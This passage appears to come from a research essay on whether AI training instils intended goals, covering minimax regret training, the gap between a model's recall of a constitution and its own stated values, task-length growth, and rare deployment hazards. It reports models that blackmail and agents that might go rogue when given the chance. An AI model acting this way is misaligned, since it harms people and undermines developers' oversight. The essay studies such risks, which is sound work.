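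We could conclude that the agent has the intended goal only if training penalized each alternative goal in at least one situation and found a policy that avoids all those penalties. Minimax regret training is meant to do this for a specified family of environments. Training for average reward supports only the weaker conclusion that the agent's goal usually calls for the intended behaviour in common training situations. Levine adds that agents trained to maximize a reward often do not adopt that reward as their goal, especially if deployment differs from training.

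The best reply is that an agent can more easily learn to pursue a goal it understands. The constitution experiments offer some support. Among the models Kutasov and colleagues trained, those that remembered the constitution better tended to answer open questions about values better and to blackmail less often. But these models had trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents, so better recall may not have caused the better behaviour.

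In the same experiments, models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently describe the values its developers intended without fully presenting them as its own.

### Does deployment widen the distribution enough?

The training distribution may not stay narrow, because deployed systems encounter far more situations than any initial training set contains, and developers can train them on their failures. After enough use, the theorems' hypotheses might nearly hold. In Levine's outline of how AI systems are built, developers respond to failures during use by revising the training data, the tests and even the definition of the desired behaviour. Richens and colleagues also expect agents to need some learning during use in environments that nobody can fully model beforehand.

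The argument is strongest for goal depth. One common measure is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that AI systems complete about half the time. By Levine's account, this length grew from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours by May 2026, doubling about every seven months and growing faster towards the end. Suppose a sixteen-hour task contains one sub-goal per minute, or 960 in all, and an agent achieves at least half of the best possible success rate on every goal of that depth or less. The goal theorem would then determine a probability of 0.5 to within about 0.03, but for a probability of 0.001, the error could still be twice the probability itself.

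Reducing that error to a tenth of the probability 0.001 would take goals with a depth of about 400,000 sub-goals. If the depth agents can handle doubles every seven months, they would reach this level in about five years, and each further tenfold reduction in the probability would add about two years. By this estimate, the depth the theorem requires for moderately rare events is not absurdly far away.

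But the calculation assumes that success on long tasks extends to every goal of the same depth. Deployment adds goals that people want, and these rarely resemble the diagnostic goals. Longer tasks may therefore supply the required depth without the required variety.

When a training distribution covers more situations, a low average regret can guarantee less about each one. A mean regret of 0.01 across ten equally common situations limits regret to 0.1 in each, but across 1,000 it allows complete failure (a regret of 1) in ten of them.

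Widespread use reveals rarer hazards. A situation with a probability of about three in a billion per use is 95% likely to appear at least once in a billion independent uses, but would probably not appear in a million. Continued training can then prevent repeat accidents, provided the first one was recoverable and someone noticed it.

Other dangerous situations may stay rare however widely people use a system. If developers prevent agents from having opportunities to go rogue, ordinary use will provide few examples of how agents would behave if they had one. Attackers also adapt to defences, as they did against the Go programs, so the distribution of attacks can change in response to the training meant to cover it. Developers can usually widen the training distribution better by simulating the hazards they have identified than by waiting for those hazards to occur in deployment.
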